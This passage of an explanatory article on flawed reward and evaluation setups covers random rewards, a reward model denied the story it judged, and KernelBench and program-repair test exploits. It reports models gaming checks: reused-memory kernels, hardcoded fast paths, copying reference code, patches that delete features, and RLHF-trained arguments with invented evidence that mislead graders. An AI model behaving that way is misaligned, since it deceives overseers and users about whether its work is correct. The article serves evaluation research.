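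This result is much weaker than the format collapse. Each reward had only one training run, with one random seed, and the drop from 0.460 to 0.320 is seven problems out of 50. Treated as independent samples, the two scores are only about 1.4 standard errors apart. The ranking also changed when the models sampled their words at random, as they do in training. All three trained models then beat the untrained model's 0.265 on the last-number measure, scoring 0.343 with the lenient reward, 0.325 with the last-number reward and 0.282 with the strict-tags reward. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing an extraction method, but it does show that how a model generates its answers can determine whether a run looks successful.

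### Random rewards that raised test scores

A separate test with a sound evaluator would have exposed the Open-R1 default and the format collapse, but even a real rise on a separate test does not show that the reward function works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was correct. According to the abstract, randomly assigned rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers.

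Unlike the constant reward in Open-R1, a random reward changes the policy. If the evaluator rewards each of eight rollouts by coin flip, all eight rewards match in only 2 of 256 cases, so nearly every group produces nonzero advantages and an update. The score rose even though one would expect updates from rewards unrelated to the answers to push the policy in no particular direction. Researchers have offered several explanations for the rise.

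Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm stops pushing a token (a word or part of a word) up once its probability has risen by a fifth, and down once it has fallen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 1, so clipping only ever stops the downward pushes on it. Random pushes then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most, which helps if its usual habits in mathematics are good.

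*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. It argues instead that stronger models gain more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Clipping also cannot be necessary in every setup, because the clipping limits have no effect with TRL's default of one update per batch of rollouts.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, without having been shown the full question. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic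 problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports this explanation and looks for the mechanism inside the network, on the hypothesis that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

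Part of the gain may not have come from learning of either kind. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when questions were put in the official chat template, the markers that set off a user's message, because the models had never trained on it. Much of the apparent improvement only restored what the model could already do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the papers' reported scores with official or standardised ones. They argued that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

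However, memorisation does not explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic word problems. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They took one copy from the end of general pre-training and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen data. They trained both copies on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of rollouts.

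| Source of the rollouts | Copy trained | Accuracy at start | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both copies received the same answers and scores, so the difference between them must come from what each had already learned. This is evidence against an explanation based only on how many wrong answers the policy writes. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. A slightly later copy then rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real test problems when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never got above 23% without it. They conclude that random-reward training can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use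 reliably.

The conflict with Wu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they also found that training was unstable. In the most striking row of the table, the best run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain was only 4.5. A developer who tried 16 seeds and published only the best run could make a coin toss look like a successful reward function.

Contamination and the template probably account for much of the original Qwen result, and clipping looks doubtful as the main cause. For someone testing a reward function, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. On MATH-500 the correct reward beat the random one by 7.7 points, and that difference is better evidence about the reward than the full 29.1-point gain. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings is therefore a useful control, provided that the developer compares averages over several seeds for each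 reward. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on problems the model cannot have seen and on more than one family of models.

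## A reward model that was never shown the story it judged

The Open-R1 checker could not read some of its answer keys. In another well-known case, the evaluator lacked part of the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training language models to answer questions about long stories and write short programs made them more convincing but hardly more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then reported that the reward model for the story questions had never received the stories.

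### The original study

Wen and colleagues studied whether a policy that exploits the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would also fool people. RLHF trains a policy with a learned reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues had done with GPT-2. For each answer, Wen and colleagues distinguished whether it was correct, how a person with limited time judged it, and what score it earned in training.

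The story questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Each question offered the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, had to pick one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained the policy with PPO against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

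For programming, they used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each, but rewarded the policy for passing only the two easiest tests. The two-test reward was meant to imitate human graders, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that of the full set of tests (0.49).

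In the main study, 35 people graded story answers with the story in front of them and had three minutes for each answer. Another 10 students graded programs and had ten minutes for each. The table gives their verdicts on the model's answers from before and after training. False acceptances are the share of wrong answers that graders accepted as correct, counted only on questions the model got wrong both times.

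| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Human error rate | False acceptances by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The graders spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazier. Those answers contained more believable invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones still passed the graders' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and false acceptances grew much less, so their training code could improve a model.

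They described all this as misbehaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", unlike the misbehaviour in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately built flawed rewards or prompts. The re-examination disputes that description.

### What the reward model and the policy received

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study and found the problems while rerunning its code. During training, both story reward models received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut its input off at about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage.

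Suppose one story makes answer A correct and another, with the same question and choices, makes B correct. A reward model that receives neither story must give the same argument for B the same score in both cases. More training data would not help, because the reward model can only learn what arguments for correct answers usually look like, and a policy can imitate those arguments while defending a wrong answer. Without the story, the reward model also cannot distinguish a made-up quotation from a real one.

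Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of problem mathematically for human evaluators who observe only part of what happened. Let s be what really happened, o(s) the part that the evaluator observes, and G(s) the true value. The evaluator has to average over everything that might lie behind the observation:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over all possible situations s′, and B is the evaluator's belief about how likely each one is. Training then maximises G_obs instead of G. If an evaluator believes that arguments with a quotation are right 70% of the time and those without one are right 50% of the time, adding an invented quotation raises G_obs by 0.2 without changing G.

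Lang and colleagues prove that if the best policy by G_obs is not also the best by G, it either causes the evaluator to overestimate it more than the truly best policy does, gives up some G to make a good impression, or does both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and observations that depend only on what happened, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not how far a particular run will follow it.

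Shortening the stories reduced the reward the policy could earn by answering from the text. Chandna and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o check whether each shortened story still settled its question, and it judged that about 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples did not. A policy that got every answerable validation question right and guessed the others with 50% accuracy would score 13.6% + 86.4%/2, or about 57%. That is little better than chance, though it is not a strict ceiling, since some answers can probably be guessed without proof in the text. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge because it chose the correct answer from the full story more than 90% of the time.

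When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. If the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, such a model scores about 50% regardless of its arguments. When nearly all rollouts choose B, they differ mostly in their arguments, so training can improve little except persuasion. The released starting model, which had only imitated human answers, already chose B 88.5% of the time, so the habit began before the faulty reward was applied. But a reward model without the story could not correct it.

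The reward model's missing input may have mattered more than the policy's. Correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly, and if that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something from them.

### The repaired run and its ablation

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens, less than the length of an average passage, so they had to switch to the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing a letter, whereas the original had asked for the letter first. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones.

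Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. The appendix shows a training curve that starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. On a question with two choices, 36% is worse than guessing, which suggests that many early answers were unfinished or had no readable letter. Some of the improvement on that curve may therefore come from learning to complete an answer. But completing answers cannot lift a guessing policy above 50%, so the last 20 points or so must have come from choosing better.

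The repair changed several things at once, so they also ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change. They kept the new model and new instructions, but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy of it.

| Run | Model | Story | Instructions | Accuracy | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | withheld or shortened | letter first | about 52% → 50% | yes |
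| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | withheld or shortened | reasoning first | little above chance | no |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1 | complete | reasoning first | 49% → 72% | no |

The last two rows differ only in the story, and withholding it removed most of the gain in accuracy. The first two rows have the same faults in the story, but reward hacking appears in only one of them, so either the newer model or the new instructions was enough to make it disappear. The summary of the re-examination still attributes the hacking in simulation "entirely" to the missing information, which its own ablation contradicts. A run with Llama 3.1 and the old instructions would have helped separate the two explanations, but each run took eight A100 GPUs about three days, and Chandna and colleagues did not do this one. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because changing the model or modestly changing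 the instructions makes it vanish.

Whether the ablation shows reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when accuracy falls while reward rises. Wen and colleagues had described it as a large improvement in the training reward without an improvement in correctness. In the ablation, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, which fits Wen and colleagues' description quite well. The original fall in accuracy was only about two points, so it differs little from staying flat. Human graders would need to judge whether the ablation's arguments had become more misleading, but the re-examination did not repeat the human study.

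It also retested only one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model. The task-specific reward model had the same gap in its input, so its result is open to the same doubt. The programming result is more reliable because its evaluator ran the code and needed no story, and the paper described the weakness of using only two tests. Length limits also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics doubted that this explained most of the effect.

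### Whether people judge with as little information

In their reply, the original authors defended the missing story as part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check every claim against a long text, and that a reward model without the text imitates this. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that no part of their setup explicitly rewarded deceiving people.

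This defence has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, and the graders had three minutes. But in three minutes a grader could still search the story for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do without the story. The defence also applies poorly to the general reward model, which was trained on comparisons made by users who knew what they had asked, and then had to score answers with most of the task removed.

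The reply cites two earlier studies in which the judges also did not see the story but had other help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and in most formats a second model argued the other side.

| What the judge had | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and choices only | 48% | 60% |
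| One advocate, with verified quotations | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing advocates, with verified quotations | 76% | 88% |

The setup with a single advocate, who is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, is closest to that of Wen and colleagues. Even with verified quotations, the advocate barely helped the language-model judges, and their accuracy fell as the advocate became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues warned that without verification, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. The other precedent, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from only one.

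Those studies did not train the advocates by reinforcement learning, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on the same reading test using the verdicts of a judge that saw only quotations from the story. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training a lone advocate brought no such gain. An evaluator can therefore be useful without the full text if something else in the setup exposes false claims.

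Chandna and colleagues answer that the original setup had none of these aids and that the paper did not mention the missing story. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers had no reason to take the omission literally. Whether or not this counts as a bug, the result is evidence about training with an evaluator that cannot check the facts, which may well happen in practice. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF, with the relevant text supplied, teaches models to mislead.

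### Checking what an evaluator can know

The starting model chose B so often that counting its answer letters would have revealed a problem before reinforcement learning began. To find the cause, a developer can print the exact text that reaches the policy and the evaluator after all templates and length limits are applied. Reading the data-loading code is not enough if a later function shortens the text. The printout also shows the opposite fault, where the evaluator receives text it was meant to ignore.

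The next step is to have a person grade from the printout alone, using equal numbers of arguments for right and wrong answers. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who saw only the question and choices got 60% right, while readers with the full text get about 89% on the hard questions of this test. On 50 printed examples, that is about 30 correct verdicts versus about 45, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If a careful person does no better than someone who has not read the argument, the evaluator probably lacks something it needs.

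An automatic version of this check replaces one input with another and scores the same answer again. In this case, changing the story would have left every score the same, because the evaluator never saw it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) applies a similar test to current reward models. It scores each answer under the wrong prompt and measures the drop in score in standard deviations of the ordinary scores.

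However, a reward model that receives an input may not use it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting the question from the input of reward models for mathematics changed their scores little. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four tests was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single unselected solution. Substituting another question, or changing the numbers in the original one, changed the scores more. A developer who only tests deletion could therefore wrongly conclude that the reward model ignores the question, when it does react to a question that contradicts the solution.

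## GPU code checked on one input size and one kind of random data

Running a program shows only whether it works on the inputs tested. KernelBench, a popular benchmark for GPU code, tested programs for each task on inputs of a single size, with one kind of random values.

Developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs, graphics chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Writing fast kernels seems ideal for reinforcement learning because an existing program can supply the correct output for any input and a timer can measure the kernel's speed.

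### Five random inputs of the same size

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks. In each task, the model is given a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and must write a faster replacement. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs match, it times each program over 100 runs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the replacement's.

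Each task fixes the size of its inputs. The values typically come from a standard normal distribution, which puts about 95% of them between −2 and 2.

Ouyang and colleagues defended the choice of five inputs by testing 100 generated kernels with five inputs and again with 100. Fifty kernels passed every test both times, and 19 returned wrong values on every test. The other 31 crashed, did not compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some tests and failed others, so a sixth test would probably have added little. But all the tests used the same input size and distribution, so the experiment could not reveal faults that appear only with other sizes or distributions.

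Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, shows how such a fault can arise. It turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / Σ e^(x_j)

A numerically stable softmax kernel first subtracts the largest input from every input, which keeps the exponentials small without changing the result. A kernel that skips this step does less computation and still gives the right answer on standard normal inputs. But a single input of 89 breaks it, because e^89 is larger than any number the usual 32-bit format can hold. A standard normal distribution practically never produces such a value, so a million more tests on the same kind of data would not expose the fault.

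Testing on only one input size can also hide bugs. Kernels usually process data in blocks. With blocks of 256 numbers, a list of 4,096 fills exactly 16 blocks, while a list of 4,100 has four numbers left over. A kernel that ignores leftovers passes every test on the first list and fails on the second. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tested 24 kernels, nine of them with bugs, on varied sizes and against a more precise reference. These tests caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The set of kernels was purpose-built, so the results do not show how common such bugs are in practice.

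Testing a kernel on more input sizes takes little extra work because its reference program gives the correct output for any input. In ordinary software, somebody has to write each unit test, so there are often few of them.

### Answers that hardly depend on the input

Some KernelBench tasks were easy to pass for another reason. One pattern was mean(softmax(x)), the average of the numbers that softmax returns. Take the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to about 31.19. Dividing each by this total gives

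0.032, 0.087, 0.237, 0.644

These add up to 1, so their mean is 1/4. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so with n inputs the mean is 1/n, whatever the input values are.

A kernel can therefore write 0.25 without reading its input, pass every test and achieve a very large speedup. This kernel is correct, and a good engineer might make the same simplification. But a policy that had learned to look for constant answers would get the same reward as one that had learned to write fast softmax kernels.

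METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed KernelBench in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). It removed tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random input to another, since a kernel could pass them by returning a stored answer. It also removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because the evaluator accepted errors of up to 0.01 and a kernel that returned only zeros could pass them. METR reported removing 45 of the 250 tasks, although KernelBench's developers later gave the number as 43.

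### The reused memory in Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

METR also threw out one kernel because it was implausibly fast. METR suspected that the kernel had received memory the reference program had just used, which still held the correct answer. METR published this on 14 February 2025. Six days later, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released a system whose results depended partly on the same fault.

The system wrote kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for NVIDIA's GPUs. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that the kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those 186 and speedups of at least 50× for a few operations. Clark recounts in *Import AI 401* that Sakana advertised speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

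Clark adds that a Twitter user examined some of the released kernels and found that one passed when run after the reference program but failed when run before it.

Suppose the correct output is 6, 15, 24, 33. The reference program writes these numbers into memory, then releases the memory without erasing it. The kernel is then allocated the same block for its own output. If it calculates only 6 and 15, the block still contains 24 and 33, and the evaluator marks the answer correct. A kernel that writes nothing would also pass. If the kernel runs before the reference program, the positions it doesn't write to contain whatever was there before, and the comparison fails.

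Sakana acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. In the same statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised to readers and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha expected the true improvement to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

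In September the company published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured an average speedup of 3.13× for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels that had passed KernelBench's check showed false speedups of 50× to 120×.

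Changing the order of execution removes only this one exploit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes another evaluator that reused the same input in every timing run. A kernel could calculate the answer once and return the stored copy in later runs, and some reported speedups exceeded 1,000×. Using a new input for each run would prevent this.

### From search to training

Sakana's system used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. Without changing the parameters of existing language models, it showed them up to five earlier kernels, asked for new ones, tested the new kernels and put the successful ones into later prompts.

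The lesson also applies to reinforcement learning because, like search, it favors kernels with high measured scores. If one proposed kernel in a thousand exploits a bug, a search that tries a thousand has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). If the bug also makes the kernel look 100 times faster, the search will rank it above every kernel that doesn't exploit the bug. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy so that it produces such kernels more often.

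Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model on 180 KernelBench tasks with GRPO. An incorrect kernel scored 0 and a correct one scored

0.3 + speedup

In the simpler version of their training, each group had 16 rollouts. If 15 kernels are correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, each scores 1.3. If the last is wrong but passes with a false speedup of 100×, it scores 100.3. Its advantage is then +3.87 and each correct kernel's is −0.26, so the update makes all the correct kernels less probable. Even if one of the correct kernels ran twice as fast as PyTorch, its advantage would be about −0.22. It would have been +3.87 if the wrong kernel had instead been correct and as fast as PyTorch.

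Baronio and colleagues had noticed the reused memory and made the evaluator run the new kernel before the reference, but they still saw other reward hacking. A small model often copied the PyTorch reference into its answer, or wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. Because the small model rarely wrote a correct kernel, these were often the only answers that earned a positive reward, and training reinforced them strongly.

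The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, and added rules that gave a score of 0 to any program containing certain text. The rules banned PyTorch's neural-network functions, the words `try` and `except`, which introduce a fallback, and `pass`, which had appeared in programs that merely inherited the reference code. These rules take little compute, but they would also reject a correct kernel that contains a harmless `try`. They also don't catch a kernel that does its own calculations and gets them wrong on untested inputs.

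The final model, Kevin, produced a correct kernel for 82% of 100 test tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Each model had 16 attempts at a task, with eight rounds of revision per attempt. With a single attempt, Kevin's rate was 46% and QwQ-32B's was 11%. The mean speedup of the best kernels rose from 0.53× for QwQ-32B to 1.10× for Kevin.

Kevin had not trained on these 100 tasks, so memorising answers cannot fully explain its improvement. The evaluator checked each task at one fixed size, and Baronio and colleagues caution that their speedups apply only to those sizes. Some of the kernels counted in the 82% may fail at other sizes.

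### Version 0.1 and the hardware limit

In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's developers repaired most of the tasks that METR had flagged and replaced only those they could not fix. They kept some unusual operations that also occur in real models.

Tasks with recurrent networks needed a different fix. These networks keep a *hidden state*, a set of numbers they update as they read a sequence. The original programs stored this state internally, so it could carry over from one call to the next. In version 0.1, the program takes the state as an input and returns it as an output, so the evaluator can control and check it.

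The lab also enlarged many inputs, because dozens of tasks had finished in microseconds and the time to start a kernel distorted the measurements. The ReLU task's runtime, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Each task still had only one input size. A new function, `rand_mix`, can draw values from several distributions, including some that produce more extreme values and some that produce only positive ones. It is optional, and the default remained the standard normal distribution.

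Larger inputs can weaken the correctness check. The n outputs of softmax add up to one, so their average is 1/n, which shrinks as the list gets longer. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found a softmax task whose largest correct output was about 0.000004, far below the permitted error of 0.0001. A kernel that returned only zeros would have passed this task and one other out of the 60 examined. With a less precise 16-bit number format, for which the permitted error was 0.01, the same kernel would have passed four tasks. Two kernels in the study's results had benefited from this, one with a recorded speedup of 1.74×.

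The lab's other addition was a guideline for recognising impossible speeds. Consider the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip, in a format that uses two bytes per number. Each entry of the result takes about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the whole calculation takes

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion of these operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 137 billion / 990 trillion seconds, or about 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also read two matrices and write a third, about 101 million bytes in all, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. It can move data while doing arithmetic, so the minimum total time is the longer of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel using the standard method of multiplying matrices appears to finish sooner, either it has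 skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, no correct kernel of this kind could be more than about 1.45 times as fast. A reviewer could reject a reported 50× speedup without further investigation. But an incorrect kernel that took 0.15 milliseconds would pass this check, since the limit rules out only impossible speeds.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that such a limit rarely caught anything on its own. Together with checks for other kinds of gaming and for programs that merely called PyTorch, it removed between 7 and 314 attempts per experimental setup. Without the checks, the average speedup in one setup would have been 5.34× instead of 2.85×. Instructing the agents not to game the test was unreliable, and in one case gaming attempts rose from 50 to 95 after the researchers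 did so.

### Different values and held-out settings

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's size. The kernel passed, with a speedup of 374×, because the version of the benchmark tested drew values between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Standard normal inputs would have exposed the error, since about half of them are negative.

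Zhang and colleagues added tests that multiply the same inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The −1 test catches the ReLU kernel. But none of the scaled inputs comes near 89, so the softmax kernel that skips its subtraction would still pass.

The researchers also let PyTorch use a faster mode of the chip that many developers already use. With the new tests and this fairer comparison, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison. The new tests mattered most on single operations, where they alone reduced the average from 1.37× to 1.17×.

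These tests varied the input values but kept the sizes fixed, because Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one size. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) instead required kernels to work across different settings and measured how often improvements carried over.

The study used 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, three language models and an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each run, a model revised a working kernel and received each revision's speed and correctness on a few known configurations, such as particular input sizes. The search kept a revision only if it raised the score. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel once on a configuration the search had never run.

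In 53 cases, the final kernels were at least 5% faster than the starting ones on the known configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over.

| Reason | Cases | Example | Known configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the known settings | 9 | A fast path for one value of a parameter | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong on code that never ran | 2 | An incorrect constant | 36.5× | Wrong output |
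| Method suited only to the known data | 3 | Assumes evenly spread values | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Chip already near its limit | 1.26× | 1.00× |

Gallego classes the first 11 cases as gaming, the next three as overfitting and the last two as benign. No one had told the models to cheat, but in the first example the model's explanation referred to the fast path as "the benchmark case". The gaming label fits less well for another of the nine tuned kernels, which looks more like overfitting. It contained no special branch, and its rewritten routine was fast in the tested mode but three times slower than before in the other mode, which the model's reasoning never mentioned.

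The 30% is a rough figure because each model attempted each task only once. If the 53 cases were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44%. The 30% may also be too low, because three task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake and four kernels passed with the help of a branch written for that configuration. When Gallego repeated those tasks without the disclosure, the new kernels had no such branches, and one model's result on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×.

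A held-out test configuration has to be hard to guess as well as secret. Two of the tests caught kernels tuned for sizes such as 256 and 1,024 only because the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, were not powers of two. The held-out test also has to measure speed, since all nine tuned kernels gave correct output. In reinforcement learning, if the score on a fixed held-out size entered the reward, that size would no longer be held out. Drawing a new size from a large range for each group of rollouts would make a special branch for any one size nearly useless.

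Tests inside a complete system are stricter still. *FastKernels* (2026) put winning sets of kernels into software that serves AI models to users, and only 20% ran correctly without changes. Speedups of up to 6.6× shrank to at most 1.25×. A kernel speeds up only its own part of the work, so the smaller speedups are not by themselves evidence of faulty kernels. If that part takes 20% of the running time, even an infinitely fast kernel makes the whole system only 1.25 times as fast.

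## Software test suites that accept wrong fixes

Most software has no reference program like those in KernelBench. Bug fixes written by a policy in training are instead judged by a few handwritten tests, which have to represent everything the program should do.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

Researchers met this problem well before language models could write patches. Early systems for automated program repair made small changes to a buggy program, ran the tests on each version and reported the changes that passed. The best-known system, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

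| System | Reported patches | Pass the existing tests | Correct | Pass, but only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Only 12 of the 588 patches were correct. Of the 181 that passed the tests, 163 had the same effect as deleting a piece of code or inserting a single `return` or `exit` statement. (A few of these deletions were correct repairs, so the last two columns can overlap.)

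Patches that deleted code often passed because one test exposed the bug and no other test used the same feature. In libtiff, an image library, a faulty check against integer overflow rejected valid input. No test depended on the check, so patches that removed it passed, even though they reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues built a system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It correctly repaired three bugs, at least as many as any of the other systems. They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with extra tests that its earlier wrong patches failed. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, it found none, which suggests that stronger tests can reject wrong patches without leading a system to a correct one.

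Qi and colleagues suggest that thin test suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, one of which found that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the available tests but failed independent ones.

The other 407 patches in the table did not pass the existing tests. Most of the libtiff test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means success, and ignored its output. The test script for the programming language PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could make the script quit with code 0 after a test had failed. In 2025 OpenAI reported a similar fault in a reinforcement learning run, where ending a program early counted as passing.

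Skipped tests can cause the same error. The Python test runner pytest exits with code 0 even if it skips every test, so an evaluator that checks only the exit code will reward a patch that makes pytest skip them. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the outcome of each test so that skips aren't mistaken for passes.

### How the evaluator scores a repository task

Many current benchmarks and training sets for bug fixing follow the format of SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch.

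The patch must then pass two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else.

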